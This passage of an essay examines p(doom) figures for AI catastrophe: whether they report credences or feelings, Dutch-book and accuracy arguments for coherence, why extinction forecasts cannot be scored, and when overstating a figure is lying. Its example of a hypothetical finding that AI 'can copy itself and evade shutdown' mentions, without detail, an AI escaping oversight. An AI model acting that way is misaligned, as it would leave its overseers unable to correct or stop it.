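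The strength of this argument depends on its assumption about what a believer would do. That assumption is reasonable for a p(doom) of 99% within ten years. Under the savings rule, the professor should save about a hundredth of the normal amount, so a full pension would need an explanation, but Bloom never found out whether the professor had one.

At more common figures, heavy borrowing would be reckless. Someone with a 20% p(doom) who borrowed $50,000 for ten years at 8%, with nothing due until the end, would have an 80% chance of owing about $108,000. Most lenders would also want monthly payments from the start. Tyler Cowen has suggested betting against the stock market instead, but that requires good timing. Someone who expects a collapse by 2030 could lose everything in a 2029 boom, even if the collapse came in 2032.

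*You can't really bet on doom* attributes most of the inaction to social pressure. A campaigner who has spent her pension on travel and a bunker will struggle to convince a senator that she is serious. If so, a campaigner who keeps an ordinary pension does so partly for appearances, and visible behaviour can be as strategic as a stated number. Private choices are better evidence of what someone believes, as are choices that would leave the person worse off if the figure were insincere.

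People also underreact to dangers they don't doubt. The same essay cites research finding that people who know they will die soon give away a little more and run down some of their savings, but apart from medical bills their spending hardly changes. A researcher with a 30% p(doom) can likewise go on living much as before without being a hypocrite. Whole societies may underreact too. Growiec and Prettner judged current spending on AI safety to be far too low.

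Caplan's argument assumes that people form beliefs first and then act on them, but people can also avoid forming a belief because acting on it would be hard. Gowers admits that he put off thinking about extinction from AI because of what he might then have to do. He wondered whether he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years. He had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. Someone who keeps a low p(doom) in this way would act consistently with that figure, but neither the figure nor their conduct would depend much on the evidence about AI.

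## Whether coherence and Dutch-book criticisms apply to expressive figures

A speaker's figures can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a speaker uses "doom" to mean a catastrophe that only advanced AI could cause. She tells an audience that there is an 80% chance of someone building advanced AI this century, a 50% chance of doom if that happens, and a 10% chance of doom overall. Her first two figures imply at least a 40% chance of doom overall, so the three together violate the laws of probability. This is a mistake if she was reporting her credences, but less obviously one if she picked each number to convey a feeling.

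The multiplication rule holds regardless of the evidence about AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the rule to separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that humanity never recovers from it, and calls the rule an accounting identity, not a risk estimate. The rule doesn't determine which figure the speaker should change. She could raise doom overall to 40%, lower doom given AI to 12.5%, or lower the chance of advanced AI to 20%. Saying that doom could also happen without advanced AI wouldn't help her, because any other route would add to the 40%.

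### The Dutch-book argument

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each fair by a person's stated probabilities, that together lose that person money whatever happens. Ramsey mentioned the danger in passing in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". In 1937, Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief coherent if nobody could make such a book against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who is 51% confident that a claim is true and 51% confident that it is false. She would pay $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1.

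The speaker with three figures is in the same position, provided she will take either side of a bet at the odds her figures imply. A bookmaker offers her three trades:

- She pays $50 for a bet that returns $100 if doom happens. If nobody builds advanced AI, he refunds the $50.
- She pays $40 for a bet that returns $50 if someone builds advanced AI.
- He pays her $10, and she owes him $100 if doom happens.

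She should consider each price fair, since $50 is 50% of $100, $40 is 80% of $50 and $10 is 10% of $100.

| Outcome | Bet on doom given AI | Bet on AI | Bet on doom, which she sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds advanced AI | $0 | −$40 | +$10 | −$30 |
| Advanced AI, no doom | −$50 | +$10 | +$10 | −$30 |
| Advanced AI and doom | +$50 | +$10 | −$90 | −$30 |

If she had put doom overall at 40%, she would have received $40 for the last bet and broken even in every case. More generally, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss for someone whose odds obey the laws of probability.

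A single p(doom) figure can't be incoherent, because any number from 0% to 100% can belong to a coherent set of probabilities. That includes Yampolskiy's 99.9% and Andreessen's 0%. Disagreement between two people doesn't make either of them incoherent. A bookmaker could sell a $100 bet on doom for $25 to someone at 25%, buy the same bet for ten cents from someone at 0.1%, and keep $24.90, but each customer would consider their own bet fair. Amodei gave two figures, which added up to 100%, but most public speakers give only one, so a critic who wants to test them for coherence has to ask for more.

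### Where the bets break down

Since nobody can collect after extinction, a selfish speaker would pay nothing for the first bet and would sell a bet on doom at any price. Her betting prices for doom and for doom given AI would both, in effect, be zero. Those prices are consistent with her 80% for advanced AI, since 80% of zero is zero. The bookmaker therefore couldn't exploit her, even though her stated figures contradict each other.

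If she gave the same three figures for a disaster that left people alive to settle the trades, such as a failed AI takeover of one country, she would still lose $30.

Even then, she might have good reasons to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for his bus fare. He would accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because he might have to walk home. Someone can therefore think each trade is fair but be unwilling to make all of them, and anyone can avoid the loss by declining to bet.

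The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out another gap in the argument. If the bookmaker took the opposite side of every trade, the speaker would gain $30 for certain, so by the same reasoning people ought to be incoherent. Hájek called this the "Czech book". He solved the problem by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Only an incoherent person would then accept a certain loss, while a coherent person could also make a certain profit, for example by buying $1 bets on heads and on tails for 40 cents each.

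The Dutch-book criticism doesn't apply to the father sighing over his baby, because he never offered his 20% as a betting price and no bookmaker is trying to exploit him. If incoherent expressive figures are flawed, it can't be because they lose people money.

### Versions that need no bets

Brian Skyrms, a philosopher of science, read Ramsey as using the bookmaker only to dramatise an inconsistency. Ramsey had complained that an inconsistent person's choices would depend on exactly how the options were offered, "which would be absurd". The speaker's bets show this dependence. Her first two trades together leave her $60 better off if doom happens and $40 worse off if it doesn't, the same result as a $100 bet on doom that cost $40. Yet in the third trade she valued a $100 bet on doom at $10. The philosopher Brad Armendt called this a "divided-mind" inconsistency, because she has two opinions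 about one thing.

David Christensen wanted to show that the fault lies in the beliefs themselves, whether or not anyone is willing to bet on them. He imagined a "simple agent" who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. If a set of beliefs would justify this agent in accepting as fair a set of bets that guarantees a loss, he argued, the beliefs are defective, even for people who care about other things. For a bet on doom, the simple agent would have to value dollars equally even in the outcome where everyone is dead. The encyclopedia's objection is that beliefs justify bets only in combination with preferences, so Christensen hasn't shown that the beliefs alone are to blame.

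That objection does little to help someone who uses her figures to make decisions. Suppose the speaker ran a charity. She would tell an adviser 10% if he asked her for the risk of doom, but 40% if he took her through it step by step. Whether she funded a safety programme might then depend on how he asked.

Another argument doesn't rely on bets or preferences about money. Its defenders, including James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, say that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) illustrates it with the Brier score, which counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and penalises each credence by the square of its distance from that value. On this score, a speaker who gives doom 10% and no doom 95% is less accurate than someone who gives 7.5% and 92.5%, whether or not doom happens.

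| Credences | Penalty if doom happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% doom, 95% no doom | 0.9² + 0.95² = 1.7125 | 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.0125 |
| 7.5% doom, 92.5% no doom | 0.925² + 0.925² = 1.71125 | 0.075² + 0.075² = 0.01125 |

The coherent pair does better by 0.00125 in both cases, and the speaker can work this out without knowing anything about AI. The improvement is small because her figures added up to only 105%, and it grows with the square of the excess over 100%. Mathematicians have proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every case, and that no set does this to a coherent one. The proof covers the Brier score and any other continuous proper scoring rule.

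Ben Levinstein objected that how much accuracy matters can depend on what happens. Suppose the speaker would regret an error in her figure for doom ten times as much if doom happened, because she would have failed to warn people. With that weighting, no coherent pair beats her 10% and 95% in both cases. But someone whose credence in doom was 10% would then get her best expected score by stating about 53%, so the score rewards people for sounding the alarm as well as for being accurate.

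### The case for an exemption

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the accuracy argument is about beliefs, degrees of belief and other attitudes "whose role it is to represent the way the world is". A cheer doesn't have that role, and different rules apply to different attitudes. Schroeder (2011), in *attitudes and epistemics*, pointed out that a rational person can suppose both a claim and its opposite for the sake of argument, but can't believe both.

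Hope also has looser consistency requirements than belief. On Schroeder's account, someone who expects advanced AI to be dangerous can reasonably hope that it arrives and is safe without hoping that it arrives, though she can't reasonably be more confident that it will arrive and be safe than that it will arrive. So if the speaker's 80% conveyed excitement about the technology, her 50% conveyed dread of its effects, and her 10% conveyed faith in people to sort things out, there is no reason why the numbers should multiply as probabilities do.

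Bargaining positions don't have to be coherent either, but they should be honest. A union that asks for a 10% pay rise on Monday and 6% on Friday hasn't contradicted itself. A campaigner who tells one committee 90% and another 30%, to get the most she can from each, has misled at least one of them about her credence, though the credence itself may be coherent. As the philosopher Michael Titelbaum noted, people could have degrees of confidence even if statements about probability rarely or never expressed them. A clash between someone's figures therefore proves only that they aren't all coherent credences. It doesn't prove that the person was being strategic, since about 7% of the respondents to AI Impacts' anonymous survey also gave probabilities that couldn't all be right.

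People who accept a working probability can change it from one purpose to another. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines when rival states would keep to an agreement on AI. It takes p(doom) to be at least 10% "for the purposes of our analysis", and also works out what would follow from 5% and from 33%. Using all three figures is not incoherent, because they are working assumptions rather than credences.

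However, the exemption for working probabilities does not apply within a single calculation. If an analyst assumed an 80% chance of advanced AI, a 50% chance of doom given AI and a 10% chance of doom in the same spreadsheet, the results would depend on which cells she used, because the first two figures imply at least a 40% chance of doom. She might believe none of the figures, but she has accepted them as premises, and contradictory premises are no use for planning.

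### The case for holding speakers to the norm

Other people do arithmetic with published figures. Growiec and Prettner took p(doom) estimates from PauseAI's list, divided each into four components and used them in a model of economic growth. If someone on the list had given a figure only to show support for a side, the model would still have used it as a probability. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* bases its 10% figure partly on researchers' survey answers, on the grounds that those answers allowed for the possibility of international coordination, so the risk without coordination should be higher. This inference is reasonable only if the researchers' figures obey the laws of probability.

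The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush argued in *Coherence, Truthfulness, and Efficiency in Communication* that speakers owe coherence to their listeners. Nobody has time to state every relevant belief, so listeners fill in the rest by assuming the speaker accepts the obvious consequences of what she has said. If she doesn't, she misleads them about her beliefs, even if she believes everything she says.

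In Roush's example, someone asks a woman how a lecture was, and she replies that the lecturer was prompt. Her listener will suspect that the lecture was bad, but she can correct him by saying she didn't mean that. He will also assume she doesn't think the lecturer is always late. If she then writes in a reference that the lecturer has never been on time, she can't excuse herself by saying she didn't mean "prompt" to rule that out. Likewise, if a speaker tells a senator that the probability of advanced AI is 80% and the probability of doom given advanced AI is 50%, the senator is entitled to conclude that the speaker puts doom at 40% or more. The speaker can't take that back by saying she never meant to suggest more than 10%.

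People can break this rule innocently. Roush recalls that the philosopher David Lewis once found he believed that Nassau Street ran east–west, that the nearby railway ran north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had never considered all three beliefs together. An honest speaker could arrive at 80% while thinking about technical progress, 50% while thinking about the difficulty of controlling AI, and 10% while thinking about her children's future. Roush compares such a speaker's responsibility to that of a homeowner with a run-down swimming pool. If a guest slips because of a fault the owner knew about but the guest couldn't see, the owner may be liable even without wishing anyone harm.

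The duty covers only consequences that are obvious and relevant to the conversation. Most people can multiply 80% by 50%, but few could multiply Carlsmith's six probabilities in their heads. A speaker who read those six out at a public meeting and gave an overall risk of 10% instead of 5% would therefore mislead hardly anyone. At a forecasting workshop, people would expect her to notice the discrepancy.

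On Yalcin's view, which his *Bayesian Expressivism* (2012) calls "credal expressivism", people who call doom 20% likely are expressing a degree of belief, not a feeling such as fear, so the view doesn't excuse incoherent figures. Swanson, in *Probability in Philosophy of Language*, gives the example of a man who knows that Bob bought four of the 100 tickets in a fair raffle and says there is a 4% chance that Bob won. The man is giving an estimate, though arguably not describing the world, in which Bob has either won or lost. He still couldn't sensibly add that there is a 99% chance that Bob lost.

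Expressivists also have to answer Geach and Searle's objection by explaining how people reason with sentences about probability. A theory that let someone assert probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10% for the same event without fault would fail to explain this. Expressivism about probability therefore supports the demand for coherence.

Roush allows speakers three ways to avoid misleading people: being coherent, saying nothing, or warning listeners not to draw the usual conclusions. The last option protects many expressive figures. The sighing father gives this warning through his tone. If Yudkowsky is right that people at parties swap p(doom)s like star signs, everyone there knows not to use them in calculations. The protection is lost when a guest repeats the number to a reporter, who can't pass on the tone.

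### Claiming authority and then retreating

Critics can accuse some speakers of letting others treat a figure as an estimate, then calling it an expression of feeling when someone challenges it. Imagine a campaigner who says on television that her p(doom) is 90%. Newspapers print it as an expert's estimate, and a committee asks her to testify because of it. At the hearing, a statistician asks how she arrived at the number. She gives a 50% chance of advanced AI this century and a 40% chance of doom if it comes, which makes 20%. When he points this out, she answers that 90% was only her way of saying how frightened she is.

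She got her hearing because people took the number for a credence, and saying "I'm terrified" probably would not have got her one. When the number was questioned, she asked the committee to treat it as a gesture. It would have been fair to warn people of this before the broadcast, but doing so afterwards is an evasion because they have already relied on what she said.

Sceptics can do the same with a low figure. Suppose an investor tells legislators that the risk is 0.01%, and they drop a bill because of it. He later agrees that there is a 10% chance of someone building superintelligence and a 5% chance of doom if they do. Those figures imply a risk of 0.5%, 50 times what he told the legislators. If he replies that 0.01% just meant "stop worrying", then he too has let people treat a gesture as a credence. A figure of 0% is even harder to defend in this way, since it commits the speaker to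 giving doom no chance under any conditions that might actually arise.

The accusation doesn't apply to everyone who gives rough figures. Hinton's joke about "naught percent and 100 percent" was plainly not a measurement. But when he called his 10–20% figure a wild guess, he was warning listeners that the evidence was weak, not telling them that he was only expressing a mood. If he also gave figures for the separate steps, they would still need to be consistent with the total.

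How speakers respond to an inconsistency in their figures is evidence of whether they meant them as credences. A speaker who replies "you're right, 40% was too high" accepts that the figures should be consistent, as credences should be, while one who calls the inconsistency irrelevant probably never meant them as credences. A careful speaker who uses the figures strategically would pretend that hers were credences, but she would have to give up one of them to do so, possibly the one that served her purpose.

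### What imprecise credences excuse

Honest speakers can also give clashing figures because their credences aren't exact. The philosopher Isaac Levi has argued since the 1970s that it is sometimes rational to have no definite probability for something. In a passage from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he says that this can come from "a very clear and cool judgement" about what the evidence supports, and need not come from confusion about one's own mind. Anna Mahtani lists Levi, Joyce and the economist John Maynard Keynes among many writers who have represented credences as ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* quotes the logician George Boole, who in 1854 called it "unphilosophical" to claim that the strength of an expectation, considered as an emotion, could be put on a numerical scale.

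On the usual version of this idea, a person's opinion is a set of probability assignments, each of them coherent. Suppose the speaker finds anything from 60% to 90% plausible for advanced AI, and anything from 5% to 60% plausible for doom if it comes. If she allows every combination, her range for doom overall runs from 3% to 54%. Her 80%, 50% and 10% each fall within the corresponding range, but no single assignment contains all three, so she has been picking numbers from different assignments in the set.

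Her ranges would also protect her from the bookmaker. Under a common rule for betting with imprecise credences, she would pay at most $3 for a $100 bet on doom and sell one for no less than $54, so he couldn't buy it from her for $10. But the ranges only partly excuse what she told the audience. People who heard three exact figures couldn't know how wide her range was for each, and she could have avoided the problem by stating the ranges.

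Roush observes that when someone isn't confident a defendant is innocent, we don't conclude that she is confident of his guilt, since she may think the evidence is too weak to support either. Similarly, a speaker who gives doom at least 10% and survival at least 60% leaves the other 30 percentage points open. But "at least 10%" for doom and "at least 95%" for survival are incoherent even as vague estimates, because the minimums add up to more than 100%. A range of 20–40% for extinction is also incoherent alongside 5–10% for existential catastrophe, because existential catastrophe includes extinction and so can't be less likely.

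Imprecision also lets a strategic speaker choose a number to suit her audience. If her range is 3–54%, she could tell a committee 54% and investors 3%. Each number belongs to some coherent assignment she considers plausible, but each audience would badly misjudge how uncertain she was. Giving both the whole range, as Leike did with his 10–90%, would mislead neither.

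## Whether calibration can be asked of these figures

Coherent figures can still be badly wrong. Yampolskiy's 99.9% and LeCun's figure of under 0.01% can't both be close to the truth about the same event. Forecasters usually judge accuracy from a long record, by checking calibration and applying a scoring rule to each forecast.

### Why scoring fails for extinction

Suppose a woman's credence in an event is *q* and she states the probability *p*. Under the Brier rule, which penalises the square of her error, her expected penalty is

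*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so she does best by stating her true credence.

If the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to penalise her when it happens. The first term disappears, and her expected penalty is only

(1 − *q*)*p*².

If a forecaster can be scored only if humanity survives, her best answer is 0% unless she is certain of doom. Under the Brier score, a forecaster with a credence of 50% expects a penalty of 0.125 for saying 50% and none for saying 0%. Andreessen's 0% would get a perfect score in any future where someone survived to check it. A different formula wouldn't help, because any rule that rewards people only if humanity survives has the same best answer for everyone.

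Paying people partly in advance would restore the incentive. For a $100 prize, an organiser could pay the woman $100 × (2*p* − *p*²) immediately and $100 × (1 − 2*p*) later if humanity survives. If she says 10%, she gets $19 now and $80 later. If she says 90%, she gets $99 now and owes $80 later. She again does best by stating her true credence, provided she values money equally at both dates and pays what she owes. Colbourn had trouble guaranteeing such a payment for a bet that ended within a few years, and few people alive today could settle a bet in 2100.

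Scoring rules also differ in how they treat small probabilities. If an event happens, the Brier penalty is 0.98 for a forecaster who gave it 1% and 0.9998 for one who gave it 0.01%, so the second forecaster's greater confidence barely increases the penalty. The logarithmic rule, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, gives these forecasters −4.6 and −9.2, and gives minus infinity to anyone who said 0%. Karger and colleagues preferred it for existential risks for this reason, but nobody could apply it after a catastrophe that left no survivors.

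### What one event can show

The Cosmos Institute points out that a superforecaster's 17% for a ceasefire is useful because the same person gives 17% to hundreds of other events, and about 17% of those happen. It says no outcome could show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong. The same is true of a single 30% forecast of rain, but a weather forecaster makes a new forecast every day, so we can check how often it rains when the forecast is 30%.

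A single outcome can count heavily against an extreme figure. Yampolskiy gave humanity a 0.1% chance of surviving the century after June 2024. Someone who put p(doom) at 10% gave survival 90%, so survival would favour that person over him by 900 to 1. It would hardly distinguish that person from someone who said 30%, who gave survival 70%. Extinction would count just as heavily against the lowest figures, but no one would be alive to make the comparison.

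### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a state owes people a justification when it limits their freedom, and that there are only three known ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is by induction from similar past events. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers. People have compared extinction from AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

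A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Scientists combine theory with induction to estimate the risk from asteroids. They use the frequency of thousands of small impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin the world's farming. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government.

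The remaining basis for these figures is subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think relying on it only excuses forecasters from explaining themselves. They found that participants in the 2022 tournament mostly gave the same kind of speculative reasons as anyone else. A quarter of the AI experts in the tournament put extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too low to tell apart from zero on a graph.

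They also suspect that people in AI safety use a high p(doom) to show their identity and commitment to the cause. They don't measure this, but their main argument doesn't depend on the suspicion being right, because sincere figures could also be unjustified.

A good record on other questions doesn't reassure them. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, that record would not make anyone believe it. They add that a record can't expose a habit of overstating tiny risks. In their example, two forecasters know the exact chance of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answered different questions, it would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, for their average scores to show reliably who was better.

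Counting only the rare events would be much quicker. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, whereas if 1% were right, at least one would happen about 95% of the time. An organiser could therefore detect such overestimates with a few hundred well-chosen questions. The objection about elections and aliens is harder to answer, because nobody knows which rare events are similar enough to extinction.

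A reader objected that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about an unprecedented event. In a footnote, they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable rule for a state, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller. They also use numbers selectively, remarking that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their threshold for optimism near 0.015%.

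### The case for using numbers anyway

Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) defends giving probabilities for one-off events. Suppose engineers conclude that a crewed landing on Mars by 2050 is "very unlikely". The same phrase would describe reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, though the chances differ greatly. A space agency might also plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, so a percentage would be more helpful.

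Alexander denies that stating a probability is a claim to expertise. Someone can give a 50% chance of heads for both a fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction, despite knowing much more about the first. Listeners who want to know how much thought went into a figure can ask. If critics won't call such numbers probabilities, he suggests calling them "shmrobabilities" and using them in the same way. His own figure for the chance of AI destroying all humans before 2100 was 20%.

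The Cosmos Institute replies that the new name doesn't resolve the question. It argues that if the number is a rough heuristic, people should stop using it in expected value calculations, and if it is a serious input to policy, it should meet the standards for such inputs. But people calculate with rough numbers when they have nothing better, and they can test whether halving or doubling the figure would change the decision.

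Alexander is less convincing when he says that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. If that person divided the future into good, mediocre and disastrous instead of doom and no doom, the same reasoning would give 33% for disaster. He doesn't rely on this, because he thinks everyone knows something relevant, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world.

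In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger defended publishing estimates as a help to public debate. He said people in congressional hearings on AI assume that the risk is large enough to matter but rarely state what they think it is. With a published set of estimates, he argued, they can say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters and explain why. He compared this to the surveys that have recorded economists' expectations for inflation since the 1960s. Inflation forecasts, unlike forecasts of extinction, can soon be checked, so the comparison supports tracking how opinions about extinction change but not trusting their accuracy. Karger also said a policymaker can't easily rely on a number without an explanation, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

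### Scoring something else

The tournament's organisers avoided the long wait by rewarding people for predicting each other's estimates, a method called reciprocal scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked in some settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies, but doubt that it works for human extinction from AI. Contestants have little evidence to find through extra effort, and they can now start from the medians published after the first tournament. Karger and colleagues had acknowledged that agreement between teams could come from shared misconceptions.

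*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered AI Impacts' broadest question. The middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with between 0% and 70% for researchers. The models would do very well at predicting each other, but they probably learned from much of the same text, including people's published figures, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

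Forecasters can also score predictions of earlier events that bear on doom. To choose these events, Karger and colleagues proposed an "evidence ratio", which divides the difference an event would make to the average forecast by how much individual forecasts vary. Suppose a panel's average p(doom) would be 20% if an event happened and 5% if it didn't, and individual forecasts typically varied by ten points either way. The ratio would be 1.5. An irrelevant event, such as the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series, should have a ratio of about zero. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 candidate questions. Such questions can test people's expectations about the next few years, but the answer to even one of the best questions in the eight-week project would have closed little of the gap between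 the worried group and the sceptics.

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. The superforecasters' low figures for extinction in the earlier tournament therefore needn't mean that they dismiss AI's dangers in general.

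In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the project Harford described, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), in which AI models research the questions online and update their forecasts every week. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results. The four models' median forecasts for the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity were 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. (Harford's "less than 5 per cent" for 2050 may come from a later update.) The models also forecast lesser harms, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

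Harford thinks smaller losses might tell us something about larger risks. titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths from current AI would be weak evidence about the future systems people fear. An accurate forecast of AI-assisted fraud would support the forecaster's judgement about fraud, but a takeover might happen in a completely different way. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that both keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did solve one.

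### Saying 10% when you believe 5%

A person who picks a number for its effect isn't aiming at calibration, but can still be dishonest. In "Lying and Certainty" (2018), the philosopher Neri Marsili argued that a speaker can lie without being certain that a statement is false, as long as she thinks it more likely false than true. On this view, someone who tells a crowd "AI will kill us all" but thinks the chance is 30% is lying. Marsili also considered statements that express a degree of belief, which a speaker can make insincerely by sounding more or less confident than she is.

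Suppose a researcher's credence in doom is 5%. She expects her listeners to halve whatever she says, so she says 10%, and they settle on 5%. Whether she has lied depends on why they halve her figure.

If everyone in the room knows that speakers double their figures, a speaker who doubles hers is only expressing her credence in a form her listeners can convert back. Similarly, a family that keeps its kitchen clock ten minutes fast isn't deceiving anyone who lives there. She could announce the rule without spoiling its effect.

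If a researcher doubles her figure because she expects listeners to suspect exaggeration and halve it, and they do, they end up with a true belief about her credence. She has lied if lying requires only asserting what one believes to be false, but not if it requires an intention to deceive. She has also justified their suspicion, and they may halve the next researcher's honest 5% to 2.5%.

Listeners may instead trust her but give equal weight to their own opinion. A senator at 0% who averages his figure with her 10% also arrives at 5%, but he now falsely believes that her credence is 10%. He meant to give her opinion half the weight, and she has tricked him into giving her real opinion all of it. She has both lied to him and manipulated him, even if 5% is the best estimate anyone could make.

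Someone with a credence of 5% who says 10%, expecting listeners to halve it, is lying unless the audience is a small group with a known convention of halving. A public audience won't share that rule. Some people will take the 10% at face value, and reporters and economists will copy it without discounting it. A company head with a credence of 5% who says 2.5% because he thinks the public doubles frightening numbers is also lying.

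Karger and colleagues considered a similar temptation, which arises if policymakers ignore any risk below a "noticeability threshold" of, say, 1%. Someone who believes the risk is 0.5% may then want to round up. They thought researchers should educate the policymakers instead, because distorted forecasts would destroy researchers' credibility. A researcher could point out that a 0.5% chance of extinction amounts to 40 million expected deaths. Policymakers can then act on the undistorted forecast if they decide that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm.

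An expressive figure should at least be in proportion to the feeling behind it. The father sighing over his baby would be insincere if he felt no dread, and someone who says 99% out of mild unease, or 0% out of mild impatience with the question, is exaggerating. But no rule converts fear into a percentage, so the father can't use this standard to choose between 20% and 10%.

### How to state a clearer figure

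Speakers could prevent many misunderstandings by adding a few details. Suppose a researcher gives 5%.

| What to add | Example | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Event and date | "AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050" | Mistaking one outcome or period for another |
| Assumed response | "If governments pass no new AI laws" | Treating the risk as fixed |
| Range | "Anything from 2% to 12% seems reasonable to me" | False precision |
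| Other people's views | "I'd have said 10% before hearing my colleagues" | Counting the same opinion twice |
| What would change it | "15% if METR finds by 2030 that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown" | A figure that no evidence can move |

The event and date are the most important details, and both are short enough to fit in a headline. The Forecasting Research Institute's launch post described Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but he had said that things might go "really, really badly". Reporters will certainly make the same mistake if professional forecasters can.

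A p(doom) figure depends on how its holder expects people to respond, because people can reduce the risk. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that the chance of extinction from an asteroid is lower if people would try to deflect one, but that doesn't make trying unnecessary. Similarly, a p(doom) that is low because someone expects strict regulation is not a reason to oppose regulation.

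Alexander would leave listeners to ask how firmly a speaker holds a figure, which works in conversation but not on television. Speakers can give an audience some of this information by stating a range and explaining what it means.

The most demanding addition is to say what would change the figure. Suppose the researcher's figure is 5%, she gives the METR finding a 10% chance, and she would move to 15% if it occurred. She should then expect to fall to about 3.9% if it didn't, because the two possible figures, weighted by their chances, should average to her current one (10% of 15 plus 90% of 3.9 is about 5). A strategic speaker could invent such numbers, but by the end of 2030 anyone could check whether she had changed her figure as she said she would.
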